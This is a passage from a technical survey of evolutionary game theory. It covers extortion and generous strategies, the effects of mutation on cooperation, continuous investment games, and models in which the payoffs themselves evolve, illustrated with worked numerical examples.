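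Mistakes can also help stabilise both cooperation and defection, because they reveal differences between strategies that would otherwise stay hidden. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which players take turns and sometimes err. They considered every strategy that a machine with one or two internal states can carry out. Populations settled into one of three equilibria. Two were uncooperative: unconditional defection, and Grim, which never forgives. The third was an alliance of cooperative strategies led by Forgiver, which punishes a defection once and then offers cooperation again.

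### Extortion and generosity

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson found a threat of a different kind. A player who remembers only the last round can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the partner does. An extortionate player uses this to take the larger share. In the donation game, the player can enforce

own payoff = χ × partner's payoff

for any χ above 1. The table gives a strategy that does this with χ = 2, for b = 3 and c = 1 in a match of unlimited length.

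| Last round | Chance of cooperating next | Change from last move | Own payoff minus twice the partner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.8 | −0.2 | −2 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 0.3 | −0.7 | −7 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 0.5 | +0.5 | +5 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column treats cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. After mutual cooperation, for example, the extorter goes from 1 to an expected 0.8. Over a long match these changes must average zero, since a player can't keep moving towards cooperation or away from it forever. Every number in the last column is ten times the change beside it, so that column must average zero too. The extorter's average payoff is then twice the partner's.

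The partner's best reply to an extorter is to cooperate every time. It then earns 1.14 per round and the extorter earns 2.29. If it refuses, both end up with nothing. Extortion therefore looks like a serious danger to fair cooperation.

Extortion does badly when agents copy successful strategies, because extorters eventually meet one another. Each then tries to earn twice as much as the other, which is possible only if both earn 0. In a population of extorters, a lone unconditional cooperator earns 1.14 from each match, while each extorter earns 2.29 from its match with the cooperator and 0 from all the others. In any population of more than three agents, the cooperator therefore has the higher average and spreads, even though it earns less than its opponent in every match.

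Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin (2013) studied the opposite kind of linear strategy, which they called generous. A generous player accepts the larger share of any shortfall from full cooperation. With a factor of 2, if the partner earns 0.5 less than the full 2, the generous player earns 1 less. Two generous players earn the full 2 each. Stewart and Plotkin found that generous strategies resist replacement and can replace uncooperative linear strategies in all but the smallest populations, where helping a partner also helps a competitor. This result assumes fixed payoffs. When payoffs evolve along with strategies, cooperation can collapse again.

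How agents update also matters, because a learner that adjusts to its partner is easier to extort than a population of imitators. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations*, placed agents on networks where each one played only its neighbours. Extortion disappeared when agents copied neighbours who earned more. When agents instead switched to whatever would earn the most against their current neighbours, extortion could survive alongside four other strategies, provided that the temptation to defect was large or some agents had many more neighbours than others.

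### Why some mutation helps

Tkadlec and colleagues found that a moderate amount of mutation greatly increases cooperation, even though mutation keeps bringing defectors into a cooperative population. In their simulations, mostly of 100 or 200 agents, each agent either adopted a random strategy, with probability u, or compared itself with another agent and tended to copy that agent if it earned more.

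When the mutation rate was close to zero, there was little cooperation if the helper lost more than half of what the recipient gained. At a mutation rate of about 1%, cooperation was high even in many of these cases. At 100%, agents chose at random and cooperated half the time. As the mutation rate fell from 100%, cooperation first dropped towards zero, then jumped to nearly 100% at a mutation rate of roughly 10%, and sank again as the mutation rate approached 0.01%.

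Their explanation is that rare defectors make retaliation worthwhile. In the running example, if 1% of agents defect, tit for tat earns 0.09 more per match than unconditional cooperation. This small but constant advantage holds back the drift towards leniency. Mutation also keeps adding reciprocators to a defecting population, making it more likely that enough will be present at once to spread.

Tkadlec and colleagues tested the first part of this in a model with three types: defectors, unconditional cooperators and a tit for tat that forgives 10% of defections. An agent that helped lost 0.7, and the recipient gained 1. With mutation rates between about 2.5% and 6%, agents cooperated around 90% of the time. Below about 0.4%, almost all of them defected almost all the time. When the unconditional cooperators were replaced with a second, identical type of defector, cooperation became high at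 all sufficiently low mutation rates, because unconditional cooperators could no longer replace tit for tat by neutral drift.

Larger populations strengthen the effect. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) simulated populations of up to 100,000 agents. With 1,000 agents, strong selection and a mutation rate between 0.5% and 5%, the population spent nearly all its time cooperating, even when helpers gave up 95% as much payoff as recipients gained. Populations of 1,000 and 10,000 reached high cooperation even when that figure was as high as 99.7%. A population of 100 tended to swing between cooperation and defection. Cooperation typically ended when reciprocators drifted into being too lenient. In large populations, mutation maintained a mix of strategies that slowed this drift.

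This is the best evidence that cooperation can persist under selection, but Nowak's main simulations use matches that never end. In matches that can end, tit for tat resists defectors only if the probability of another round (δ) exceeds the ratio of cooperation's cost to its benefit (c/b). If the cost is 99.7% of the benefit, partners would have to expect more than 333 rounds together. The mutations also favoured strategies with cooperation probabilities close to 0 or 1, and evenly spread mutations gave much less cooperation. Nowak doesn't claim that cooperation is permanently stable.

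### When mutation is too high

An earlier study seems to point the other way. *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies* (Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami, 2010) found that low mutation rates led to cooperation and high ones to defection. Each of its 1,024 agents played its eight neighbours on a grid, using Axelrod's payoffs. One of an agent's five genes set its chance of cooperating on first meeting a partner, and the other four set its chance after each possible outcome of the previous round.

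Populations switched from cooperation to defection at a mutation rate of about 2.5% per gene when offspring settled next to their parents, and about 1.5% when they could settle anywhere. Faster replacement of agents had a similar effect, since it cut relationships short. The switch was reversible. When Iliopoulos and colleagues changed the mutation rate mid-run, the population soon moved to the outcome for the new rate.

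Much of the disagreement disappears when the mutation rates are expressed in the same units. With five genes, a rate of 1.5% per gene means that about 7% of newborn agents carry at least one mutation. Nowak's populations also stopped cooperating fully when more than about 5% of agents mutated. Iliopoulos and colleagues found cooperation at "low" rates, including 0.5% per gene. That rate affects about 2.5% of newborns, which is within the range that Tkadlec and colleagues found favourable. The comparison is rough because a mutation in one gene changes only part of a strategy.

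Iliopoulos and colleagues explain the upper limit in terms of prediction. Reciprocity works if a partner's past moves help predict its next ones and if agents have adapted to the kinds of partner they will meet. When strategies change too fast, what worked against the last generation is a poor guide to what will work against the next, and defection is the safer choice.

In their simulations, agents who remembered two rounds kept cooperating at higher mutation rates, measured per genome, than agents who remembered one. In Nowak's simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, one round of memory was enough to sustain cooperation if agents could cooperate with any probability, but agents needed two rounds if every probability had to be close to 0 or 1. These results are compatible with García and van Veelen's view that intelligence can't stop the cycles, because memory can make the cooperative part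 of a cycle much longer without making it permanent.

### Treating different opponents differently

In *Emergence of cooperation due to opponent-specific responses in Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), the physicists Alexandre Morozov and Alexander Feigel propose a simpler basis for cooperation. They report high levels of cooperation without family ties, spatial structure or "explicit reciprocal arrangements". Their only requirement is that an agent's willingness to cooperate varies with the opponent, for example with its appearance or patterns of behaviour.

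In an interview for Nautilus' *Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All?* (2026), Morozov gave the payoffs as 10 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and 20 and −10 when only one player defects. These payoffs define a donation game with a cost of 10 and a benefit of 20. If each agent has a single probability of cooperating with everybody, the population falls into defection within about 500 generations. If agents can be kind to one group and nasty to another, cooperation often takes over.

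Cooperation doesn't always last. A figure released with the paper shows two populations over 2,000 generations, one of which reaches almost complete cooperation while the other collapses. AlphaGalileo's *Cooperation Beats Selfishness More Often Than Scientists Thought*, a press release for the study, describes cooperative communities as remarkably resilient to new defectors. In Morozov's more qualified account in Nautilus, one group becomes dominant and the population stays on a plateau until a new mutant outcompetes the group, and a short, chaotic transition then leads to the next plateau. A group can also become dominant because others treat it well, then collapse because its own members don't cooperate with one another.

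Morozov told Nautilus that the work "broke the shackles" of the prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs haven't changed, though, and in any single meeting a defector still earns 10 more than a cooperator would. What has changed is who receives help. In the one-meeting model of the previous section, cooperators and defectors received equal help, so the benefit b cancelled out. Suppose instead that a cooperator receives help with probability h and a defector with a lower probability k. Cooperation then pays if

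b(h − k) > c

With Morozov's payoffs, cooperators must receive help at least 50 percentage points more often than defectors. Tit for tat meets this condition in long relationships by withdrawing help from those who defect. Responding differently to each opponent is another way to create this gap, so it solves the dilemma in the same way as earlier mechanisms.

Whether they amount to reciprocity depends on what the agents respond to. A statement from Rutgers University, where Morozov works, quotes his advice to "remember who you interacted with and react in the same way". This is direct reciprocity if the reaction depends on how the partner behaved last time. García and Traulsen quote an old rule of thumb that direct reciprocity needs a face, meaning that agents must recognise each other, and Morozov and Feigel's abstract also lists consistent recognition over multiple encounters as a requirement.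 But in the Nautilus interview, Morozov mostly describes agents who recognise an opponent's group and treat the opponent accordingly. That is closer to tag-based cooperation, an established mechanism in which agents favour those who carry a particular visible mark.

Reciprocators and agents who respond only to appearance would treat a mimic differently if it looked like a member of a well-treated group but always defected. Reciprocators would stop helping it after the first round. Agents who respond only to appearance would go on helping it, h and k would become equal, and the mimic would spread. Morozov says that such deception is a subject for future research. Until someone tests it, the safest conclusion is that Morozov and Feigel have found a less demanding route to cooperation, which works as long as appearance or past behaviour reliably predicts how an opponent will act.

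Recognition can also develop through play alone. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, ran Moran processes for every pair among 164 strategies, including some that they had trained by simulated evolution. The strategies that best resisted invasion used "handshakes", opening moves that let them recognise their own kind. An ordinary unconditional cooperator fails the handshake and is detected at once, so the population can't drift towards unconditional cooperation in the usual way. But a mutant that performs the handshake correctly and only fails to retaliate later in the match isn't detected by it.

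## Can partners keep investing more in each other?

Partners who respond to each other's investments can keep raising them as long as another unit of help brings back more than the giver loses by providing it. If every unit is worth the same, investment can rise without limit in the simplest model. If each additional unit brings back less but takes no less to provide, investment stops rising at a level that depends on how strongly the partners respond, and it may later collapse.

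### Choosing an amount

In the continuous prisoner's dilemma, a player chooses an investment I, which can be any amount from zero upwards. The investment costs the player C(I) and gives the partner a benefit B(I). A player who invests x, and whose partner invests y, earns

B(y) − C(x)

The donation game is the special case in which a player can invest only nothing or one fixed amount. Suppose each unit invested costs the investor 1 and is worth 3 to the partner. Two partners who invest 1 each then earn 2 each, and two who invest 10 each earn 20 each.

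There are too many possible investments to track the share of agents using each one, so researchers use adaptive dynamics, which follows a population's typical investment as it changes in small steps. Everyone starts with the same investment x, and occasionally a mutant appears that invests slightly more or slightly less. If the mutant gets a higher payoff than the residents, its descendants replace them and its investment becomes the new x. Investment rises when the selection gradient, which is the slope of the mutant's payoff at x, is positive, and falls when it is negative.

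For players who invest the same amount whatever their partner does, the slope is always negative. A mutant receives the same benefit, B(x), from residents as they receive from one another, so its own investment affects only its costs. If everyone invests 1 and earns 2, a mutant that invests 0.9 earns 2.1. Once its descendants take over, everyone earns 1.8, and the next mutant gains by investing even less. Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, conclude that unconditional investment always evolves to zero.

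If tit for tat responds only to whether the partner helped, a player can give slightly less and still receive as much as before. Michael Doebeli and Nancy Knowlton found in 1998 that when the amount exchanged under tit for tat can evolve, it shrinks to zero. Exchange can grow only if a larger investment brings a larger return.

### Investing more after a good round

Timothy Killingback and Michael Doebeli analysed a rule with this property in *The continuous prisoner's dilemma and the evolution of cooperation through reciprocal altruism* (2002). A player invests α in the first round. In every later round it invests

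α + β × its payoff in the last round

α is the unconditional part of the investment, and β measures how strongly the player responds to its payoff. A generous partner raises the player's payoff, which raises the player's next investment.

To see when generosity pays, let each unit invested cost C0 and bring the partner B0, and suppose the match is long enough for both investments to settle. If one player's investment settles one unit higher, the partner receives B0 more. The partner responds by investing some extra amount λ, which costs it C0λ. Its payoff therefore rises by B0 − C0λ, and its rule multiplies that rise by β:

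λ = β(B0 − C0λ), which gives λ = βB0/(1 + βC0)

The first player pays C0 for the extra unit and gets B0λ back, so investing more pays if

λB0 > C0

This is the condition δb > c again, with the partner's response in place of the chance of another round. At the threshold, λ equals C0/B0. Putting that into the first equation and solving for β gives Killingback and Doebeli's result:

β = C0/(B0² − C0²)

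With B0 = 3 and C0 = 1, the threshold is β = 0.125. At that value λ is one third, so an agent that invests an extra unit loses 1 and gets exactly 1 back. The return rises to 1.5 at β = 0.2, so selection raises α, and falls to about 0.8 at β = 0.1, so selection lowers α.

Selection pushes β in the same direction as α, because a slightly higher β also raises the player's investment whenever payoffs are positive. A population below the threshold therefore can't rise above it while its members are investing. But if nobody invests, every payoff is zero, so β has no effect on anyone's investment and can change by neutral drift. If it drifts above 0.125, a mutant with a small positive α does better than the residents. Cooperation can thus evolve gradually from complete defection, whereas a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors needs luck to spread.

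### A model with no ceiling

Above the threshold, the pressure to raise α does not weaken as α grows. The table shows this for β = 0.2, with payoffs per round after investments have settled.

| α of the residents | Each resident invests | Each resident earns | A mutant with α higher by 0.1 earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| 10 | 16.67 | 33.33 | 33.39 |
| 100 | 166.67 | 333.33 | 333.39 |

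The mutant's advantage is about 0.056 in every row, because neither the partner's response nor the value of a unit depends on how much the players already invest. Under the replicator equation, where growth depends on the difference in payoffs, each step therefore takes as long as the one before. If reproduction were proportional to payoff, the same advantage would matter less as payoffs grew. With mutations of constant size, α would then grow much more slowly, roughly with the square root of time. It would still eventually pass every level, so the linear model meets the strict definition of growth without bound.

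The mutant's partners gain about 0.28 per round, even more than the mutant does. The mutant spreads anyway because most residents play one another and never receive its extra help.

The calculation has two limits. First, it treats B0 and C0 as constants, which for most realistic functions is a good approximation only when investments are small. The threshold therefore shows whether investment starts to rise from near zero, but gives little information about the level it eventually reaches.

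Second, the investments in a match have to settle. If one partner invests more, the other earns more that round and so invests more in the next. The difference between their investments changes sign every round, and its size is multiplied by β(B0 + C0), which is 4β in the example. Above β = 0.25 the difference grows, so a mutant and a resident never reach the steady payoffs the derivation relies on. Selection raises β as well as α, so a population can evolve out of the range where the formula applies. At β = 0.5 or more, even two identical partners' investments rise without limit within a single match.

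### What happens when returns diminish

Suppose instead that the benefit of an investment is B = 5(1 − e^−I) and its cost is C = I. The first small amount is worth five times what it costs, but the total benefit can never exceed 5. Two partners who invest the same amount each earn 5(1 − e^−I) − I. That is highest when one more unit would add as much benefit as cost:

5e^−I = 1, so I = ln 5, or about 1.61

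At this point each partner earns 2.39. If both invest 3, each earns only 1.75, and if both invest more than about 4.97, they would be better off investing nothing.

Whether investment evolves to 1.61 depends on λ, how strongly partners respond to each other. André and Day (2007), in *Perfect reciprocity is the only evolutionarily stable strategy*, studied long matches in which players respond to their partner's last investment and reach a stable level. Investment stops rising where λ times the benefit of another unit equals its cost, which in this example is at I = ln(5λ).

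| Partner's response to one extra unit (λ) | Investment settles at | Each partner earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 2.36 |
| 1 | 1.61 | 2.39 |

Players who follow Killingback and Doebeli's rule stop short of the best level, I = ln 5. At that level, an extra unit of investment adds 1 to the partner's payoff and takes 1 from the investor's, so the formula for λ gives β/(1 + β), which is below 1 for any β. With β = 0.1, well above this game's threshold of 1/24, investment stops at about 0.41 and each partner earns 1.27.

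Responsiveness can evolve too, and André and Day argue that selection favours perfect reciprocity, where λ = 1. In the second row of the table, residents have λ = 0.5 and invest 0.92. Suppose a mutant with λ = 0.9 ends up investing 0.1 more than usual when it plays a resident. It loses only about 0.002 per round, because the residents are at the top of their payoff curve, where small changes in investment barely affect the payoff. But when two such mutants meet, they raise each other's investment to 1.47 and earn 2.38 each. The mutants do better than the residents once they make up about 1.6% of the population, and mutants that deviate less need an even smaller share. This advantage disappears only at λ = 1, where partners invest the amount that is best for both.

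This is the most optimistic result for players with diminishing returns, but perfect reciprocity may rarely appear. In earlier simulations by Lindi Wahl and Martin Nowak, it never became established. André and Day attribute this to random mutation being very unlikely to produce a strategy that exactly mirrors the partner's behaviour. When they made 1% of all mutants perfect reciprocators in their own simulations, the strategy took over. They defend this assumption by arguing that copying the partner is biologically simple and so likely to arise often.

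Mistakes are also a problem, because two players who copy each other exactly have nothing to pull them back to the best level, 1.61, after an error. The errors add up, and the typical distance from the best level grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Players who respond gradually drift more slowly. A rule could correct the drift by investing more than the partner did when investments are low, but a partner who gives very little could then exploit the excess.

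Diminishing returns have a similar effect in groups. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations*, modelled agents on a network who contributed to common pots. Contributions went to either zero or the model's maximum when the benefit was proportional to the total contributed, but settled in between when the benefit levelled off. In one example with groups of five, agents ended up contributing about 0.53 out of a maximum of 1.

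### Booms and collapses

In Wahl and Nowak's simulations, a player's next investment was a fixed amount plus a multiple of what the partner had just invested, which is a simpler rule than Killingback and Doebeli's. Doebeli and Hauert summarise the result as an endless cycle in which more cooperative strategies evolve gradually until cooperation reaches a level at which defecting strategies can invade.

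In 1998 Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt proposed a more cautious rule, raise-the-stakes, which had a similar outcome. A player using it offers a little at the first meeting and invests more each time the partner matches the offer. The player therefore risks little on a stranger, and a partner who gives slightly less than it receives can't keep profiting from the relationship. They found that the strategy could invade a population of non-cooperators and do well against established rivals such as tit for tat.

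Killingback and Doebeli replied in 1999 that raise-the-stakes evolves into a defector. Roberts and Sherratt had compared it with a limited set of other strategies. If small mutations can change how much raise-the-stakes invests, selection gradually reduces its investments.

Raise-the-stakes would also need a stopping point when returns diminish. With the benefit function above, partners who start at 0.1 and add 0.1 every round reach the best level in round 16. If they keep adding, they are making a loss by round 50.

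Payoff-based investment looked more durable. Cooperation persisted in Killingback and Doebeli's simulations, and they presented the rule as an explanation of how cooperation both arises and lasts. André and Day show, however, that some small mutation can always invade a population of payoff-responders. They accept that a stable mixture of strategies might still maintain cooperation, but say the simulations can't distinguish such a mixture from very slow change.

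Boza, Kun and colleagues (2012) examined this with a two-species model in *Strategy Diversity Stabilizes Mutualism through Investment Cycles, Phase Polymorphism, and Spatial Bubbles*. Each individual exchanged help with a member of the other species, as plants and root fungi do, and competed for space with members of its own species. As in Killingback and Doebeli's rule, each individual made a fixed initial offer and then adjusted its investment according to its last payoff. Benefits levelled off as investment grew.

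When individuals within a species were nearly alike, investment rose and then collapsed. At first, responsive partners made larger initial offers worthwhile. As initial offers grew, strong responses led players to invest too much, so selection reduced responsiveness. Once responsiveness fell below the threshold, a generous offer no longer brought enough in return, and initial offers shrank to zero as well. Boza and colleagues compare this with the cycle from tit for tat to unconditional cooperation to defection.

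When mutations were large enough to maintain a wide range of strategies, average investment stayed high indefinitely. Individual lineages still went through the cycle, but at different times. As one pair declined into exploitation, more balanced pairs earned more and replaced it. Cooperation needed less variety when help was worth more relative to its cost. Mutation also helped cooperation in Tkadlec and colleagues' simulations of the ordinary repeated game.

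These results also change the interpretation of a 1998 model by Doebeli and Knowlton, who had concluded that mutualism between species needs both returns that rise with investment and spatial structure, with individuals competing mainly against their neighbours. In their simulations, the size of a mutation was proportional to the trait's current value. A trait near zero could hardly change, so a population that had stopped investing was likely to stay that way. When Boza and colleagues used medium-sized mutations that didn't shrink with the trait, investment persisted with or without spatial structure.

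Space still helped when mutations were small or help brought little benefit relative to its cost. Patches of matched partners formed, and in many of them one species exploited the other. Where two patches met, exploiters from each side could be paired with each other and do badly, which stopped either patch from spreading. These boundaries preserved the variety that cooperation depended on. Boza and colleagues conclude that space is neither always necessary nor always sufficient for cooperation.

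### High and low investors

A population can also split into agents who invest a lot and agents who invest little. Doebeli, Christoph Hauert and Killingback showed this in 2004 for a game in which investors benefit from their own contributions. Yeast cells, for example, release an enzyme that breaks down sugar outside the cell, and the resulting food is available to the cell itself and its neighbours. A player who invests x with a partner who invests y earns

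B(x + y) − C(x)

This is a continuous version of the snowdrift game, in which two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift both benefit if either one shovels. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, helping is the best reply to a partner who does nothing.

In one case Doebeli and Hauert simulate, the benefit is B(s) = 6s − 1.4s², where s is the total investment, and the cost is C(x) = 4.56x − 1.6x², where x is an individual's investment and can range from 0 to 1. If everyone invests x, a small increase in one individual's investment raises that individual's benefit at a rate of 6 − 5.6x and cost at a rate of 4.56 − 3.2x. The difference, 1.44 − 2.4x, is positive when x is below 0.6 and negative when x is above it, so every population of identical investors moves towards 0.6.

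It doesn't stay there, because 0.6 is the worst investment to make when everybody else is making it. A mutant's payoff exceeds the residents' by

0.2 × (its investment − 0.6)²

Mutants at 0.5 and at 0.7 each earn 0.002 more than the residents, so both kinds spread. As a player invests more, the cost of an extra unit falls faster than its benefit, so investing either more or less than the residents gives a higher payoff. This split into two groups is called evolutionary branching. With quadratic cost and benefit functions, the groups keep moving apart until one invests nothing and the other invests the maximum (Hauert, 2004, *The origin of cooperators and defectors*).

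The two groups can then coexist, because each does better when it is rare. In this example they balance when about 59% of agents invest 1 and 41% invest nothing. Both groups earn 2.69 on average, less than the 3.02 each agent earned when everyone invested 0.6. If everyone invested 0.93, they would earn 3.46 each. Selection has therefore produced some very cooperative agents while lowering the average payoff. Doebeli and Hauert call this the "Tragedy of the Commune".

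Branching is one of several possible outcomes. With other quadratic functions, investment settles at an intermediate level for everybody, falls to zero or rises to the maximum. In some cases, whether it falls to zero or rises to the maximum depends on the starting point. Luo and colleagues cite later work by Hauert and others in which network structure suppressed branching. All of these models keep the cost and benefit functions fixed, although mutations might alter the payoffs themselves. *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026) describes the effect of a changing shared resource on branching as an open question.

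In the quadratic example, high investors stop at 1 only because the model allows no higher investment. Hauert also gives an example without this cap, in which benefits level off exponentially, costs grow logarithmically, and high investors settle at about 2.1.

In another of Hauert's examples, benefits grow with the square root of total investment and costs again grow logarithmically. A population that starts with investments above roughly 4 keeps investing more until it reaches the limit of the simulation. At a high investment x, the benefit of another unit shrinks in proportion to 1/√x, but its cost shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/x, so the benefit of investing more always exceeds the cost. Diminishing returns alone therefore don't guarantee that investment will stop growing. It does stop if the cost of another unit eventually exceeds what the investor gets back, as it would for an agent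 with limited time or energy.

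## What happens when agents can change the payoffs of the game?

If the payoffs can evolve, cooperation may collapse, or the dilemma may disappear and leave cooperation as the best choice. The outcome depends mainly on whether changes that increase the reward for mutual cooperation also increase the gain from defecting against a cooperator. Cooperation is at risk when that gain grows proportionally faster than the reward.

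### Four kinds of game

In the models of rising investment, agents could choose how much to give, but the cost and return of each amount were fixed. If mutations can change these costs and returns, agents who start in a prisoner's dilemma may end up in another kind of game. Quetti, Civilini and colleagues (2025) distinguish four classes of two-player game in *Endogenous Feedback in Coevolutionary Games Reshapes the Stability of Cooperation*. The classes differ in the best reply to each move, and therefore in the predicted outcome under replicator dynamics when partners meet only once.

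| Game | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector | Result of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Defect | Everyone defects |
| Snowdrift, or hawk-dove | Defect | Cooperate | A stable mix |
| Stag hunt | Cooperate | Defect | All cooperate or all defect, depending on the start |
| Harmony game | Cooperate | Cooperate | Everyone cooperates |

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will help, and the hare otherwise.

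In the donation game, an agent gains exactly c by defecting against a cooperator, so the dilemma remains as long as c is positive.

### How higher stakes can end cooperation

Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, let strategies and payoffs evolve together in a donation game of unlimited length. Each agent had a strategy that responded to the last round, and its own values of b and c. Mutations could change either the strategy or the payoffs, but a larger benefit always came with a larger cost:

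b = γc + k

In the main simulations γ was 1.25. The populations started at b = 3 and c = 1, which makes k equal to 1.75.

Stewart and Plotkin give marine bacteria of the family Vibrionaceae as a possible example. The bacteria release molecules that capture iron, which their neighbours can also use. A mutation that improves a cell's uptake lets it get more from the shared supply but also makes it use more energy.

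Suppose everyone cooperates and a mutant appears with b = 3.1 and c = 1.08. It earns 2.02 per round while the residents earn 2, so it spreads, and so does the next mutant of the same kind. But each step changes the balance between cooperating and defecting. In the first step, the reward for mutual cooperation rises by 1% and the gain from defecting against a cooperator rises by 8%.

The table follows these changes further. A strategy is robust if selection favours no mutant that enters a population using it. The last two columns apply Stewart and Plotkin's formulas to strategies that keep cooperating or keep defecting with their own kind, counting all strategies of a type equally.

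| c | b | Each earns if both cooperate | b/c | Cooperative strategies that are robust | Defecting strategies that are robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 71% | 13% |
| 3 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 1.83 | 38% | 23% |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 1.6 | 26% | 27% |
| 9 | 13 | 4 | 1.44 | 19% | 31% |

Generous tit for tat can safely forgive at most a share 1 − c/b of defections. This limit drops to 37.5% when c reaches 5, so a population that forgives half of all defections is safe at first but can be invaded later.

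Stewart and Plotkin ran 100,000 simulated populations of 100 agents each. When only strategies could evolve, cooperation quickly became common. Once payoffs could evolve too, the benefit (b) and cost (c) of cooperating rose, and defection took over. The average payoff often fell, even though two cooperators would have earned more than ever. In the University of Pennsylvania's announcement, *Game theory analysis shows how evolution favors cooperation's collapse* (2014), Stewart said the cooperators were in a sense "paving the way for their own demise".

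Cooperation also does not recover easily in the model. When everyone defects, nobody receives b or incurs c, so selection does not push either one back down. The collapse still happened when selection was weak, when strategies changed only in small steps, and when payoff mutations were a thousand times rarer than strategy mutations.

### When higher stakes are harmless

The result depends on the link between benefit and cost. When Stewart and Plotkin held c at 1 and let b rise alone, cooperation remained stable. A higher b raises the payoff from facing a cooperator equally for defectors and cooperators, so the gain from switching to defection is still 1.

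They also tried γ = 0.75, starting from b = 6 and c = 5. The reward for mutual cooperation now grows as b and c fall, from 1 at the start to 2.25 when c reaches 0. Selection lowered the cost of helping, and cooperators replaced the defectors who had dominated at first.

Cooperation can survive a rising cost if the benefit rises fast enough. It collapsed for every reported value of γ between 1.25 and 2. But if γ were above 3, b/c would rise from its starting value of 3, and by the same formulas more cooperative strategies would be robust.

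In another version, an agent's mutation changed the benefit its partner received, while the agent still paid the cost. A mutant with higher b and c paid more and got nothing extra, so selection lowered both values. Cooperation became more common as the payoffs shrank, whereas in the original model it became less common as they grew.

Population size may also matter. With γ = 1.25, the cost can never exceed 80% of the benefit, however high the stakes go. Nowak's large populations kept cooperating at higher cost-to-benefit ratios, so a larger and more varied population than Stewart and Plotkin's might continue to cooperate as the stakes rise. But Nowak held the payoffs fixed in each simulation and used mutations that favoured extreme strategies, so his results don't establish this.

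### Leaving the prisoner's dilemma

In all these versions, the agents had to keep playing a donation game. Stewart and Plotkin removed that restriction by letting a cooperator who meets a defector recover a share α of the benefit it would otherwise miss, so its payoff becomes αb − c instead of −c. When α is larger than c/b, cooperating with a defector gives a higher payoff than defecting, and the game becomes a snowdrift game.

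Cooperation collapsed as before, but then α began to rise, because the few remaining cooperators did better with a higher α, and it reached its maximum of 1. With b = 8 and c = 5, a cooperator then earns 3 whatever its partner does, and a defector facing a cooperator earns 8. Two agents who always cooperate earn 3 each per round, while two who take turns cooperating average 5.5, though each cooperates in only half its moves. The populations ended up mostly taking turns. In Nowak's simulations with fixed payoffs, large populations also learned to take turns in many games where doing so earns the most.

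According to *Game theory analysis shows how evolution favors cooperation's collapse*, populations moved to either a snowdrift game or a stag hunt when their payoffs didn't have to keep the order that defines a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, defecting against a cooperator earns less than cooperating, so full cooperation is stable without retaliation.

Worden and Levin (2007), in *Evolutionary escape from the prisoner's dilemma*, found a more complete escape. Their model occasionally introduces variations on the moves available to players, and selection acts on the variants. The game reliably and gradually changed from a prisoner's dilemma into byproduct mutualism, in which players help their partners as a side effect of doing what is best for themselves. This is a harmony game, in which a player who switches from cooperation to defection does worse.

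Selection among moves can favor a less productive kind of help. Suppose everyone defects and earns 0. A new move that lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3 can't spread if agents meet only once. A move that raises the helper's payoff by 0.2 and the partner's by 1 can. When everyone uses it, each agent earns 1.2, which is less than the 2 they would each earn from the first move, but nobody gains by stopping.

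Worden and Levin infer that lasting prisoner's dilemmas may be rarer than people expect, because there are often many ways of interacting. Their conclusion is compatible with the collapse of cooperation that Stewart and Plotkin found. In Stewart and Plotkin's model, every improvement in mutual cooperation raised the gain from defecting, and no mutation could remove that gain. In Worden and Levin's model, the gain fell below zero. Which model fits a real case depends on whether agents can find ways to help that don't leave them more exposed to defection.

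### Paying a partner to cooperate

An agent can also reduce its partner's gain from defecting by offering a reward for help. In the running example with b = 3 and c = 1, suppose a mutant pays 1.2 to any partner who helps it. Helping now leaves the partner 0.2 better off, so a partner who notices the offer will help. The mutant receives 3, pays 1.2 and keeps 1.8, in a population where everybody else earns about 0. (Learning agents can pay each other in much the same way.)

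Akçay and Roughgarden (2011) studied mutants of this general kind in *The Evolution of Payoff Matrices*. Animals in their model adjust their behaviour to the payoffs they face, while the genes that determine those payoffs evolve more slowly. NIMBioS's *Providing incentives to cooperate can turn swords into plowshares* describes how mutants that give each other incentives can invade a population playing the prisoner's dilemma and turn the game into one of partial cooperation. The new game resembles hawk-dove.

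Akçay and Roughgarden found a stable mixture of genetic types for a large class of mutants and games, so the mutants don't necessarily take over, and members of one population can play different games with one another. Incentives can start cooperation in this model, but some defection often remains.

### A path through hawk-dove

*Evolutionary path from a prisoner's dilemma to a harmony game* (Király, Varga and Garay, 2026) describes how evolution can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game with no dilemma. Two predators attack the same herd, and each either stalks its prey or openly chases it. Chasing is the cooperative choice because it is riskier but disturbs the herd, which makes the partner more likely to succeed. The predators have no memory and never retaliate. Their body size evolves slowly and changes the payoffs, and their behaviour adapts quickly to the resulting game.

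In the numerical example, a predator of size m can eat an amount m but can catch prey of size m³. Stalking costs 0.1m and chasing costs 0.2m. A predator that misses can eat what a successful partner leaves behind. With the success rates in the example, the payoffs are:

| Size | Both stalk | Chase while partner stalks | Stalk while partner chases | Both chase | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.02 | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.11 | Prisoner's dilemma |
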